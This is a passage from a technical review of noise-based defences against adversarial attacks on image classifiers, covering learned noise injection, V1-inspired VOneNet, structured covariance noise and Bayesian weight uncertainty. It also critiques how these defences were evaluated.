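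*Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method that moves the noise inside the network. Random Self-Ensemble adds freshly drawn Gaussian noise before every convolutional layer, during both training and prediction. The designer chooses one variance for the noise on the input and another for the noise in the hidden layers. To classify a picture, the network runs several times and adds up the probabilities. More than about ten runs brought no further benefit. The method is called a self-ensemble because each draw of the noise defines a slightly different network, so one set of stored weights acts as an unlimited ensemble.

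They also give a reason why training with noise should help. For small noise, a second-order expansion turns the average loss into

$$E[\text{loss}]\approx \text{loss without noise}+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(H)$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the noise. Liu and colleagues interpret the extra term as a penalty on the Lipschitz constant, the steepest rate at which the loss can change with the input. That reading is loose, because second derivatives measure curvature and a function can be steep without being curved. For a two-class classifier with a linear last layer, however, the term has a simple form. It equals $\tfrac12 s^2\,p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 on the boundary, 0.045 at a margin of 3 and 0.007 at a margin of 5. The penalty therefore falls mostly on examples near the boundary,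 as the margin argument requires.

Adding noise to a network only after training doesn't work. When Liu and colleagues added it only at prediction time, accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures fell to about 20%. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) also reports that test-time noise with a standard deviation of only 0.02 reduced a network's accuracy to chance. With noise in training as well, the network could tolerate 0.07, though it lost some ordinary accuracy. Liu and colleagues also found that a network trained with noise but tested without it lost accuracy under weaker attacks than one that used noise in both training and testing. Some of the measured protection therefore disappears when the noise is removed at test time, which the margin argument does not predict.

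### Noise that training can adjust

Choosing a noise level by hand for each layer of a deep network is impractical, so Rakin, He and Fan (2018), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, let training choose. In the default version the noise goes on the weights. Each weight $v$ becomes

$$\tilde v=v+\alpha\,\eta,\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the weights in that layer and $\alpha$ is a learned number, one per layer, that starts at 0.25. They exempted $\alpha$ from weight decay, the usual penalty on large parameters, because it would pull the noise towards zero.

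After ordinary training of ResNet-20, a small image classifier, the noise still almost vanished, with every $\alpha$ below 0.01. The network classified 92.11% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly and none of the pictures altered by PGD. Rakin and colleagues therefore combined the method with adversarial training. The results depended on whether the noise was present while the training attack ran. When they left it out of that step, $\alpha$ in one layer rose to 5.856, so the noise there was nearly six times as large as the spread of the weights. Accuracy was 71.00% on unaltered pictures and 18.11% under PGD. With the noise included, accuracy was 84.89% on unaltered pictures and 45.94% under PGD, which was 1.1 and 6.8 points higher than with adversarial training alone on the same network.

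Even in this successful version, $\alpha$ ended below 0.01 in 12 of the 20 layers, so training nearly removed the noise from most of the network. The larger values were mostly in the first few layers, with the highest (0.771) in the fifth. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that noise in every layer makes a better classifier, although noise in the early layers also disturbs all the layers after them.

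*Learn2Perturb* (Jeddi, Shafiee and colleagues, 2020) adds learned noise to the activations of each layer, both in training and at prediction time. Each layer has a set of noise parameters instead of a single noise level, so some activations can be noisier than others. Training alternates between updating the noise parameters and the network's weights, and uses adversarial examples. Jeddi and colleagues reported networks 4 to 7% more robust to FGSM and PGD than earlier methods.

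### Rewards for keeping the noise

If the method needs adversarial training to keep the noise from shrinking, it loses its main attraction, its low compute requirements. Another option is to add a term to the loss that rewards noise directly. In *Simple and Effective Stochastic Neural Networks* (2021), Yu, Yang and colleagues use stochastic layers that compute a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for every activation from the current input, then draw the activation from that Gaussian. The amount of noise can therefore differ between pictures, unlike in the earlier designs.

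Their reward starts from a prior belief that no activation is informative, which they express as a Gaussian with infinite variance. The usual measure of distance between two Gaussians is

$$\mathrm{KL}=\log\frac{\sigma_2}{\sigma}+\frac{\sigma^2+(\mu-\mu_2)^2}{2\sigma_2^2}-\frac12$$

where $\mu_2$ and $\sigma_2$ belong to the prior. As $\sigma_2$ grows without limit, the middle term vanishes, and the only part that still depends on the network is $-\log\sigma$. Minimising the distance therefore means making $\sigma$ as large as the classification task allows. An activation that matters for the answer has to stay precise and gives up some of the reward, while an unimportant one can become very noisy.

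In practice, Yu and colleagues minimise $(b-\log\sigma)^+$, which stops rewarding more noise once $\log\sigma$ reaches a threshold $b$. They tested the network against attacks only on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with $b=16$. With natural logarithms this is a standard deviation of almost nine million, so the threshold hardly limits the noise. They averaged the gradient over several draws, and their network did better than Random Self-Ensemble and three other defences under FGSM, with or without adversarial training. It also did best under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change (in Euclidean length) that produces a wrong answer.

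### Aligning the noise with the weights

A large $\sigma$ doesn't guarantee that the noise affects the decision. Noise at right angles to the weight vector $w$ leaves the output unchanged, however large it is. Eustratiadis and colleagues therefore reward $w^\top\Sigma w$, the variance that actually reaches the output. Their loss is

$$L=L_{\text{class}}-\sum_{i=1}^{C}\ln\big(w_i^\top\Sigma w_i\big)+\lambda\, w^\top w$$

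with one weight vector $w_i$ for each of the $C$ classes. The last term keeps training from collecting the reward simply by enlarging the weights, and they apply a similar penalty to the covariance matrix.

Suppose a weight vector is $w=(3,4)$ and the total noise variance over the two features is 2. Equal and independent noise on both features gives $w^\top\Sigma w=9+16=25$. If the noise must stay independent, the largest value is $2\times16=32$, with all the noise on the second feature. Noise that moves both features together along the direction of $w$ gives $2\times25=50$. Earlier designs could produce only independent noise, so weight vectors would have to move towards the axes to align with it. Eustratiadis and colleagues learn the full covariance matrix $\Sigma=LL^\top$, generating the noise by multiplying standard Gaussian values by a triangular matrix $L$. To keep the matrix small,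 they first reduce the features to 32 for the ten-class data sets.

The theory behind the reward is a bound on $G$, the increase in the chance of error that an attack can cause:

$$G\le\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2\pi\,w^\top\Sigma w}}$$

The bound follows because the attack moves the argument of $\Phi$ by at most $\Delta/s$, and the slope of $\Phi$ is at most $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, about 0.4. The proof assumes two classes, Gaussian noise just before a linear last layer, and one new noise draw per prediction, which the attacker cannot know in advance. It also assumes a known limit $\Delta$ on how far the permitted changes can move the output of the same network without noise. Under these assumptions, the bound holds for any attack method.

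The bound limits only the gap between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack, and a bad classifier can have a small gap. With $m=2$, $\Delta=3$ and $s=10$, the bound allows a drop of at most 12 points. The chance of a correct answer is then 58% without an attack and 46% with one, both close to chance. With $s=1$, the bound is 1.2, which is uninformative because a probability cannot fall by more than 1. The theorem therefore gives a reason to add noise, but robustness also requires the classification loss to raise $m$ without raising $\Delta$. Nothing in the method limits $\Delta$, since the penalties apply to the last layer and the noise, and the feature extractor can still scale up its output.

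The best evidence for the theory comes from a small experiment in which $\Delta$ is known exactly. Eustratiadis and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten zeros from ones, with learned noise on 32 features. For a linear model, PGD finds the worst possible change, so a weak attack cannot explain the results. Accuracy never fell below the level the bound guarantees, and noise with a full covariance matrix made the classifiers more robust than independent noise did.

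For deep networks they offer only measurements. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network, they reported 93.2% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 71.4% under PGD without any adversarial training. An undefended network had 93.3% and 3.9%. They then changed one part of the method at a time:

| Version | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|
| Full method, attack averages 50 draws | 71.4% |
| Attack uses a single draw | 75.1% |
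| Independent noise on each feature | 55.9% |
| Noise learned after the weights are frozen | 41.6% |
| Prediction averages 10 draws | 68.8% |
| Adversarial training added | 70.4% |

Two of these results support the margin argument. Freezing the weights before learning the noise lowers the score by 30 points, as expected if the benefit comes from weights that adapt to the noise. Averaging ten draws at prediction time cuts the standard deviation of the noise to about a third, yet most of the measured robustness remains. This result also distinguishes the design from Random Self-Ensemble, in which averaging is supposed to help. This design's theory covers a single draw, and averaging infinitely many would recover the network without noise.

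Another point in the design's favour is that the noise enters after the features, so the gradient of each logit with respect to the picture is the same for every draw. The noise changes only how heavily the loss weights the different classes, and with two classes it cannot change the gradient's sign. This is consistent with the small difference between attacking with one draw and with 50. It's harder to explain why adversarial training, the most reliable defence known, should add nothing.

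### More variance, and noise in feature statistics

*Rethinking Feature Uncertainty in Stochastic Neural Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) drops the alignment and keeps only the reward for variance. The method adds independent Gaussian noise to the features before the last layer and subtracts $\lambda_1\sum_i\ln\sigma_i$ from the loss, with a small constant added inside the logarithm. It penalizes large weights but sets no upper limit on $\sigma$. The noise starts small and grows during training. At prediction time, the network averages 15 draws. Yang, Wang and colleagues report 93.7% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 79.6% under PGD, again without adversarial training.

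Multiplying the features and the noise by ten and dividing the last layer's weights by ten leaves every output unchanged but raises this reward by $\ln 10$, about 2.3, for each feature. A large learned variance therefore doesn't prove that the margin is wide. The reward used by Eustratiadis and colleagues does not have this particular problem, because the rescaling leaves $w^\top\Sigma w$ unchanged.

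The most recent design disturbs summaries of the features. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Statistics with Uncertainty Help Adversarial Robustness*, work with channels, the separate maps that a convolutional layer produces for one picture. Each map has a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ over its positions. Their module replaces them with

$$\hat\mu=\mu+\alpha\,\epsilon_\mu S_\mu,\qquad \hat\sigma=\sigma+\beta\,\epsilon_\sigma S_\sigma$$

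where $S_\mu$ and $S_\sigma$ measure how much the two statistics vary between the pictures in the current batch, and $\epsilon_\mu$ and $\epsilon_\sigma$ are standard Gaussian draws. The module then rescales the map to the new mean and spread. If a channel has mean 2 for this picture and the means in the batch have a standard deviation of 0.5, then with $\alpha=1$ the new mean falls between 1.5 and 2.5 about two thirds of the time.

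Training cannot reduce the noise, because no part of the noise mechanism is learned. It also cannot make the noise negligible by enlarging the features, because larger features vary more between pictures and so receive more noise. But the network's output for one picture depends on the others in the batch (Wang and colleagues tested in batches of 1,000), and a picture submitted alone would get no noise.

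They argue that attacks make pictures more alike inside the network, which reduces the variation of these statistics, and that resampling restores some of the lost differences. They measured such a shift on CIFAR-10. Their proof assumes that every adversarial example is a weighted average of unaltered pictures, which is a strong assumption in a space of 3,072 dimensions.

An experiment with FGSM on MNIST suggests that wider margins explain little of the gain in robustness. When Wang and colleagues used the noise module only in training, the network was about as robust as an undefended one. Robustness improved when the module was also active during the attack and prediction. If training had widened the margins, some protection should have remained without the noise.

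### What the papers reported

The table shows the main result that each design's researchers or their successors reported at the time. All PGD figures use the $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255. The figures for Random Self-Ensemble and Learn2Perturb come from a comparison by Eustratiadis and colleagues that does not list the number of draws.

| Design | Data | Attack | Draws per attack step | Unaltered pictures | Under attack | Adversarial training |
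|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | FGSM, limit 0.5/255 | no sampling needed | 88.9% | 78.1% | no |
| Random Self-Ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | PGD | not listed | 87.5% | 40.0% | no |
| Parametric Noise Injection (Rakin and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | PGD, 7 steps | 1 | 84.9% | 45.9% | yes |
| Learn2Perturb (Jeddi and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | PGD | not listed | 85.3% | 56.1% | yes |
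| Entropy reward (Yu and colleagues) | MNIST | FGSM, limit up to 0.5; Carlini–Wagner | several | graphs only | graphs only | tested with and without |
| Weight-covariance alignment (Eustratiadis and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | PGD, 10 steps | 50 | 93.2% | 71.4% | no |
| Maximum feature variance (Yang and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | PGD | 80 | 93.7% | 79.2% | no |
| Feature statistics (Wang and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | PGD, 10 steps | no averaging mentioned | 91.6% | 69.0% | no |

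The three highest PGD figures come from networks that weren't adversarially trained, and all three networks keep nearly all of their ordinary accuracy. If the figures are right, noise removes the usual trade-off between accuracy and robustness. But they are surprisingly high. The 79.2% comes from a ResNet-18 trained on the standard 50,000 images. The best adversarially trained networks today reach roughly 75% under AutoAttack, some with hundreds of millions of additional images. The attacks differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is a reason to examine the attack closely.

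Eustratiadis, Yang and Wang and their colleagues all ran PGD with ten steps, each a tenth of the limit. PGD starts at a random point, so a colour value that begins on the wrong side of the original has to move more than the full limit to reach the far end of its range. Ten steps of this size cannot take it that far, even if they all point the same way. This attack is good enough against an ordinary network, as the 3.9% shows, but it leaves little margin against a noisy one, where some steps cancel out.

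### Later tests of the same designs

Random Self-Ensemble's reported robustness fell the most in later comparisons. Liu and colleagues had reported 86.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the Carlini–Wagner attack, compared with 48% for the best earlier defence. Eustratiadis and colleagues list its accuracy under PGD as 40.0%, though for a different network. Yu and colleagues found that on MNIST the method resisted Carlini–Wagner well but did very poorly under FGSM, a much simpler attack, and that retuning the noise level for FGSM did not fix this.

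The Carlini–Wagner attack is easy for a noisy network to resist because of what it optimises. It looks for the smallest successful change, so its adversarial examples lie just across the boundary, where any random disturbance has a good chance of moving them back. An attacker can ask for more by setting a confidence level, which requires the wrong class to win by a given amount. For Parametric Noise Injection, accuracy fell from 66.1% at a confidence of 0.1 to 34.0% at 1, 16.0% at 2 and 0.08% at 5, in figures that Eustratiadis and colleagues took from the Learn2Perturb paper. (Their own network still had 55.0% at 5, and the one by Yang and colleagues had 83.5%.)

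Averaging over noise had much less effect on the adversarially trained designs. When Yang and colleagues attacked them with gradients averaged over 80 noise draws, Parametric Noise Injection kept 48.7% accuracy, compared with 49.4% reported earlier for the same type of network, and Learn2Perturb kept 53.3%, compared with 56.1%. These figures seem fairly reliable, but adversarial training may account for most of the accuracy. TRADES, which uses adversarial training without noise, had 56.6% on ResNet-18 in the comparison by Eustratiadis and colleagues, slightly more than either noisy design.

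The researchers used a checklist of five warning signs to argue that their results for the designs without adversarial training were not due to gradient masking (which they call gradient obfuscation). A defence is suspect if one-step attacks beat repeated ones, if black-box attacks beat white-box attacks, if attacks without a limit fail to reach 100% success, if random search finds adversarial examples that gradients miss, or if a larger limit doesn't help the attacker. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) uses Rakin and colleagues' method as its test case and rejects the checklist as proof of a sound defence.

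Weight-covariance alignment did not really pass the checklist in the first place. To show that black-box attacks were weaker, Eustratiadis and colleagues cited attacks that change between one and five pixels. But they also ran Square Attack, the gradient-free search that AutoAttack includes, and a version of PGD with 100 random restarts:

| Limit (out of 255) | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
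| PGD, 100 restarts | 73.2% | 72.1% | 71.2% | 69.7% | 56.4% | 10.5% |
| Square Attack | 51.7% | 50.4% | 49.0% | 48.8% | 44.3% | 28.6% |

At 8/255, the defended network classified 49.0% of pictures correctly under Square Attack, which has no access to the weights, and 71.4% under PGD, which has access. Normally the attack with access lowers accuracy more, as it did on the undefended network, where accuracy was 6.0% under Square Attack and 0% under PGD. So a large part of the 71.4% reflects adversarial examples that PGD did not find.

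The 49.0% is probably too high as well. With a limit of 128/255, an attacker can turn every photograph into the same uniform grey, and then no classifier can be right more than 10% of the time on ten equally common classes. Accuracy under Square Attack was still 28.6% at that limit, so Square Attack also missed adversarial examples. The PGD row is odd too, because a change of one colour step lowers accuracy by 20 points and the next fifteen steps together lower it by less than four. If the margins were wide, accuracy would fall little at first and then steeply once the attack could cross them. A plausible explanation is that noise training makes the logits large, which makes the gradient vanish for most pictures. Croce and Hein observed vanishing gradients in networks with very confident predictions.

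Maximum feature variance produced a more believable curve, with accuracy under PGD of 86.9% at 1/255, 79.6% at 8/255, 64.7% at 16/255 and 27.2% at 32/255. At 32/255, however, Square Attack was again stronger than 100-step PGD, reducing accuracy to 18.6% compared with 26.4%. The check with 80 draws lowered the main result only to 79.2%, but it addresses noise in the gradient and would not help if the gradient were close to zero. It also averaged gradients, which Feng and colleagues consider the weaker of the two methods. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Eustratiadis and colleagues reported a result under AutoAttack's version for random models. Two later designs by Yang and the same three co-authors had lower accuracy under PGD, 64.3% and 65.1%, according to the comparison by Wang and colleagues.

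Wang and colleagues did use AutoAttack, but their module's gains were much smaller than under Carlini–Wagner. Under Carlini–Wagner, adding the module raised one adversarially trained network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 0.5% to 83.7%. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the network's accuracy was slightly higher under attack (59.0%) than on unaltered pictures (58.8%). They call this a phenomenon worth investigating. The likely reason is again that the attack stops just past the network's decision boundary, which then shifts when the noise changes. For the AutoAttack test, they instead used the module to fine-tune an adversarially trained network, whose accuracy started at 46.82%. Eight of 15 noise settings improved on that figure, by at most 0.28 points, and the worst setting lowered it by 1.41 points.

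They attribute this to the targeted part of AutoAttack, which tries to produce each wrong class in turn, and conclude that the module works against untargeted attacks. This distinction is of little help to a defender, because an attacker who only wants some wrong answer can run the targeted attack on every class and keep whichever succeeds.

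## The case for noise modelled on biological variability

Neurons in the visual cortex respond differently each time an animal sees the same picture. Over repeated viewings, the variance of a neuron's spike count (the number of electrical pulses it fires) roughly equals the mean, as in a Poisson process, the standard model for events that occur at random times. A neuron that averages nine spikes will typically fire six to twelve. Yet monkeys and people still recognise the picture, and alterations too small to notice don't fool them. Several research groups therefore suspect that the variability helps and have built similar noise into artificial networks.

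Stable perception is weak evidence for this, because averaging could also explain it. If 100 neurons each average nine spikes and their noise is independent, the mean of their counts has a standard deviation of only 0.3 spikes. Real neurons share some of their noise, though, and averaging doesn't remove the shared part. The brain may just tolerate noise it can't avoid. *Stochasticity in action potential backpropagation* (2026) traces the randomness to ion channels and synapses, which limit how precise a neuron can be and make averaging and error correction necessary. But it also lists a more useful role for noise, which is to represent uncertainty.

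### Whether neural noise encodes uncertainty

Orbán, Berkes and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Variability and Sampling-Based Probabilistic Representations in the Visual Cortex*, argue that the variability itself represents uncertainty. In their model of the primary visual cortex (V1, the first cortical area to process images), each momentary pattern of activity represents one possible interpretation of the picture, drawn at random from a posterior distribution. Patterns about 20 milliseconds apart count as separate draws, and a wide spread of responses means that many interpretations remain possible. This resembles the repeated passes of a Bayesian neural network, except that the model samples interpretations of the picture instead of network weights.

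The model predicts that neurons' responses vary less when a picture has high contrast, because there is less doubt about its content. It also predicts that rotating a striped pattern changes a neuron's average response but has much less effect on its variability. Recordings from cats and monkeys agreed with both predictions. Festa, Aschner and colleagues (2021) report further support from macaque V1 in *Neuronal variability reflects probabilistic inference tuned to natural image statistics*.

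In a competing theory, the probabilistic population code, a single response of many neurons can represent uncertainty without a series of draws. Each stimulus makes some responses more likely than others, so Bayes' rule can turn that single response into a probability for every possible stimulus. The noise is then a cause of uncertainty and not the way the brain represents it. *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* (Walker, Pohl and colleagues, 2022) notes that the two theories need not contradict each other. One reason is that an experimenter can apply Bayes' rule to a response whether or not the brain treats that response as a sample.

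It is also unclear which measure of variability matters. Hénaff, Boundy-Singer and colleagues (2020), in *Representation of visual uncertainty through neural gain variability*, split the variance of a neuron's spike count into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(K)=m+\sigma_G^2m^2$$

Here $m$ is the mean count, which is also the Poisson variance, and $\sigma_G$ measures slower fluctuations in the neuron's overall responsiveness, or gain. In macaques, gain variability rose with uncertainty about the stimulus (an average correlation of 0.40), but the ratio of variance to mean did not (−0.06). This can happen because the ratio also depends on the mean. With a mean of 20 and $\sigma_G=0.10$, the ratio is 1.20. With a mean of 3 and $\sigma_G=0.25$, it is 1.19, although the gain is two and a half times as variable. Engineers have copied the Poisson part of the noise, which carries no extra information about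 uncertainty if Hénaff and colleagues are right.

### A fixed model of the visual cortex

The best-known network of this kind is VOneNet, which Dapello, Marques and colleagues introduced in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (2020). They first compared 30 image classifiers with recordings from 102 neurons in macaque V1. Networks whose activations better predicted the neurons' responses tended to be more accurate under weak white-box attacks (a correlation of 0.85, or 0.73 without the three adversarially trained networks). They therefore replaced the first block of an ordinary classifier with a model of V1.

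The replacement has three stages, and training changes none of them. First, 512 Gabor filters process the picture. Each filter detects stripes of a particular orientation and width, with settings drawn from the ranges that biologists have measured. Next, the outputs of half the filters pass through a ReLU, which imitates the "simple cells" of V1, and the other half pass through a function that ignores the exact position of the stripes, as "complex cells" do. Finally, each unit receives independent Gaussian noise with a variance equal to its activation, during both training and prediction.

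Dapello and colleagues scaled the units so that their average response to a picture matches that of real neurons over 25 milliseconds, which is 0.324 spikes. The noise on a unit with this average response has a standard deviation of about 0.57, nearly twice the signal. The network can still classify pictures because later layers combine the outputs of about 1.6 million units. The noise grows with the activation, so it adds no information about uncertainty beyond what the activation already provides. Orbán and colleagues criticise earlier theories of the cortex for modelling only this Poisson-like part of the variability.

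Dapello and colleagues tested a VOneNet based on ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier. They attacked it with PGD, averaging ten gradients at each step. The white-box figures below are averages over attacks that limit the perturbation in different ways. The corruptions include blur, fog and digital noise.

| Network (ImageNet) | Unaltered pictures | White-box attacks | Common corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
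| ResNet-50 | 75.6% | 16.4% | 38.8% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 62.4% | 52.3% | 32.3% |
| VOneNet | 71.7% | 51.1% | 40.0% |

VOneNet is nearly as accurate as an adversarially trained network under attack and far more accurate on unaltered images. But the attacks were very weak. The largest $\ell_\infty$ limit was 1/255, a single colour step, and the smallest was a quarter of that, whereas the adversarially trained network had been trained on changes of 4/255. Even these weak attacks lowered VOneNet's accuracy by about 21 percentage points and the adversarially trained network's by only 10, so VOneNet would probably be the less accurate of the two at larger limits.

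Removing the noise and retraining lowered accuracy under attack by 30.6 points, to about 20%, so the V1 filters alone add only about four points to the ordinary network's 16.4%. Accuracy without the noise rose by 2.6 points on unaltered pictures and 1.5 points on corrupted ones. Noise alone isn't sufficient either, since Dapello and colleagues got less than half of VOneNet's total improvement across attacks and corruptions when they added the same kind of noise after the first block of an ordinary ResNet-50.

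They also trained a VOneNet with noise and switched the noise off for both the attack and the prediction. More than half of the gain under attack remained. This is better evidence than any accuracy measured with the noise on, because it suggests that training with noise improved the later layers' weights, as the margin argument predicts. Gradients can mislead an attack even without noise, but accuracy fell to 0% as the limit on the perturbation grew, and attacks with more steps did more damage.

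VOneNets with and without noise predict the responses of V1 neurons about equally well, yet their robustness differs by 30 points. Similarity to V1, at least by this measure, therefore cannot explain why the noisy version is more robust. Dapello and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship between V1 similarity and robustness is far from resolved. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) adds a model of the processing before V1, aiming to improve robustness to common corruptions.

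### How noise hides an attack

Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, examined how noise affects activations inside the network. They made 50 attacked copies of each of 100 ImageNet pictures and followed the resulting clouds of activations through the layers. In an adversarially trained network, each cloud stays about equally wide from layer to layer, so a small change to the picture remains small. In VOneNet the cloud widens, as it does in an undefended network. But VOneNet's noise also produces a wide cloud over repeated runs on the unaltered picture, and a weak attack does not push the activations far beyond it.

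To measure this overlap, they trained a linear classifier to distinguish the activations of a picture from those of its attacked copies, and divided its error rate by the 50% expected from guessing. A score of 1 means the clouds are indistinguishable to the classifier, and 0 means they are fully separate. Suppose an attack shifts one activation by $d$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$. The best possible classifier then has a score of

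$$2\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{2\sigma}\right)$$

With $\sigma=1$, a shift of 1 gives a score of 0.62 and a shift of 4 gives 0.05. Doubling the noise raises the first score to 0.80. The networks also showed more overlap with weaker attacks and with stronger noise. If the overlap were complete, no later layer could distinguish the attacked picture from the original, and the network would classify both equally well.

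This protection disappears when the noise is off, because the cloud around the unaltered picture then shrinks to a point. Overlap can therefore explain only the smaller part of VOneNet's gain, which depends on noise at prediction time. The overlap test also used a weak attack, one-step FGSM with a single noise draw, although Dapello, Feather and colleagues averaged the gradients when they measured accuracy. A stronger attack within the same limit might move the activations further out of the cloud.

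Noise also makes different classes overlap. In a smaller network for CIFAR-10, increasing the Gaussian noise lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures, while accuracy under attack was highest at an intermediate noise level. With Poisson-like noise, accuracy under attack levelled off at high noise instead of falling. On ImageNet, however, a VOneNet with Gaussian noise of a fixed size was only slightly less robust than the original, whose noise depends on activation in a biologically realistic way. That dependence therefore contributes little to robustness.

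They then tested the idea on speech, using a network that had to identify the word in the middle of a two-second clip from 793 possibilities. A fixed model of the inner ear first splits the sound into 211 frequency bands, and Gaussian noise is added immediately afterwards. Robustness peaked at a noise level of 0.125, slightly less than the average signal. As with VOneNet, noise during training alone improved robustness considerably, and keeping it on at prediction time helped further. When the network was trained with noise and tested without it, the geometry of its activations was similar to that of an adversarially trained network.

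With the noise on, the speech network was only slightly less accurate under attack than the adversarially trained one, and it took about 18 hours to train, compared with 114 for the other. The accuracy measurements used sets of only 100 clips. The position of the noise is also hard to justify biologically, because sensory neurons near the ear and the eye respond much more consistently than those in the cortex.

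### Noise with the shape of past disturbances

VOneNet's noise is independent for each unit, whereas cortical neurons share some of their noise. Earlier work on recordings from mouse V1 suggested that this shared noise is largest in directions that don't matter for the task. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, by Preble and colleagues, tests whether noise with this structure protects a classifier better than unstructured noise.

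They began with a small network in the style of LeNet, a classic design, trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel grey pictures of clothing in ten classes. The method then has four steps:

1. Run each training picture through the network twice, once unaltered and once attacked or distorted, and record the activations $x$ and $x'$ at the second convolutional layer.
2. Compute the covariance matrix of the differences $x'-x$ over the whole training set.
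3. Add Gaussian noise with that covariance to the layer, rescaled to a chosen average variance per activation.
4. Freeze the weights up to and including that layer, and retrain the later layers on unaltered pictures with the noise on.

If an attack always shifts two activations by the same amount in the same direction, noise with the full covariance also moves them together. When the noise on each activation has a variance of 1, it adds a variance of 4 to the output for weights $(1,1)$ and none for weights $(1,-1)$. Independent noise adds 2 in both cases. Training with full-covariance noise therefore strongly favours relying on the difference between the activations, which the attack cannot change. Eustratiadis and colleagues also used correlated noise, but they learned its covariance during training instead of measuring it.

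Preble and colleagues compared the full covariance with a diagonal version, which keeps each activation's own variance but drops the correlations, and with an identity version, in which all activations have equal and independent noise. The average variance was the same for all three. Under AutoPGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD from AutoAttack, with a limit of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, accuracy was 54% with full covariance, 37% with diagonal and 26% with identity noise. Each figure is an average over ten trained networks, with 95% intervals of at most three points either way. (They also give 55% for full covariance at a limit of 0.166, which conflicts with their 33% at 0.16 and 25% at 0.18. The figure probably belongs to a limit of 0.10.)

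| Change to the picture | Full | Diagonal | Identity | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPGD, limit 0.16 | 33% | 8% | 4% | 0% |
| Square Attack, limit 0.16 | 75% | 71% | 59% | 6% |
| Motion blur | 64% | 29% | 29% | 30% |
| Black square over part of the picture | 78% | 48% | 44% | 46% |
| Rotation | 63% | 31% | 30% | 28% |
| Elastic distortion | 77% | 79% | 79% | 79% |

The advantage of structured noise depends on where it enters the network. At the first convolutional layer, again with a limit of 0.10, diagonal noise gave 56% and full-covariance noise 49%. Diagonal noise at the first layer was thus at least as good as full-covariance noise at the second. Adversarial training did better than either. Under ordinary PGD with the same limit, it reached 74%, compared with 57% for full-covariance noise.

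The covariance can also come from pictures with random pixel noise instead of attacked pictures. When Preble and colleagues measured it this way, the network was almost as robust to AutoPGD at a limit of 0.04 (69% instead of 72%) and more robust at 0.18 (33% instead of 25%). For small pixel noise, the differences $x'-x$ are that noise after it has passed through two layers. Structured noise may therefore work partly because it resembles noise on the picture itself, a much older defence.

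An appendix repeats the test on CIFAR-10 with a small vision transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches. The noise enters after the first block. At the best noise level for each limit (4/255 and 8/255), noise with full covariance gave significantly higher accuracy under PGD than the simpler versions, though there were only four training runs. As on Fashion-MNIST, stronger noise lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures. Preble and colleagues take that loss as a sign that they have not found the ideal noise shape, which would add almost no noise along the directions that separate the classes.

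The measured robustness may overstate the real robustness, depending on how the attacks worked. Preble and colleagues do not mention averaging gradients over noise draws, or say clearly whether the attacks targeted the noisy networks or the original one. If the attacks followed single-draw gradients of a noisy network, some of their steps cancelled out. If they targeted the original network, the results show only whether adversarial examples made for that network also fool a version retrained with noise. In either case, a better attack could lower the accuracy. It could also narrow the gap between the three kinds of noise, because full-covariance noise is strongest in the directions that attacks use and may disturb the attacker's gradients more.

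Two results make this a serious concern. First, stronger noise improved accuracy under the gradient-based attacks, but often not under the gradient-free Square Attack or natural distortions. Second, the structure of the noise mattered much less under Square Attack. Any noise raised accuracy from 6% to at least 59%, and using the full covariance instead of the diagonal version added only four points.

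The natural distortions avoid this problem, since blurring or rotating a picture involves no gradients. The structure of the noise clearly matters here, since independent noise did nothing against motion blur, while full-covariance noise more than doubled accuracy. But noise measured on one type of distortion gave little or no protection against most others, apart from a few similar pairs such as snow and changes in brightness. A designer who knows that the pictures will be blurred could also train on blurred pictures directly, and Preble and colleagues do not compare their method with that.

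## The case for Bayesian weight uncertainty

In the designs described so far, the noise comes from a designer's choice, a reward in the training loss or measurements of neurons. A Bayesian neural network instead infers from the training data how much its weights should vary. Supporters expect that averaging over the weights will cancel the gradients that attackers follow, and that a manipulated picture will reveal the attack by making the sampled networks disagree.

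### Why the gradients should cancel

A handwritten digit from MNIST is a list of 784 numbers, but almost every such list looks like static. The lists that look like digits lie on a thin surface in the space of all possible pictures, called the data manifold. The training data determine the right answers on this surface but not just beside it. A network can therefore classify every digit correctly and still change its output steeply when a picture moves off the surface.

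Suppose a picture has only two values, $u$ and $v$, all real pictures have $v=0$, and the correct class depends on whether $u$ is positive. The networks $u+3v$ and $u-3v$ both classify every real picture correctly. For a picture with $u=0.2$, an attacker can raise $v$ by 0.1 and take the second network's output to $-0.1$, which is the wrong class. The average of the two networks is $u$, so changing $v$ doesn't affect it. If each value can move by at most 0.1, the attacker can only lower the average to 0.1, which still gives the correct class.

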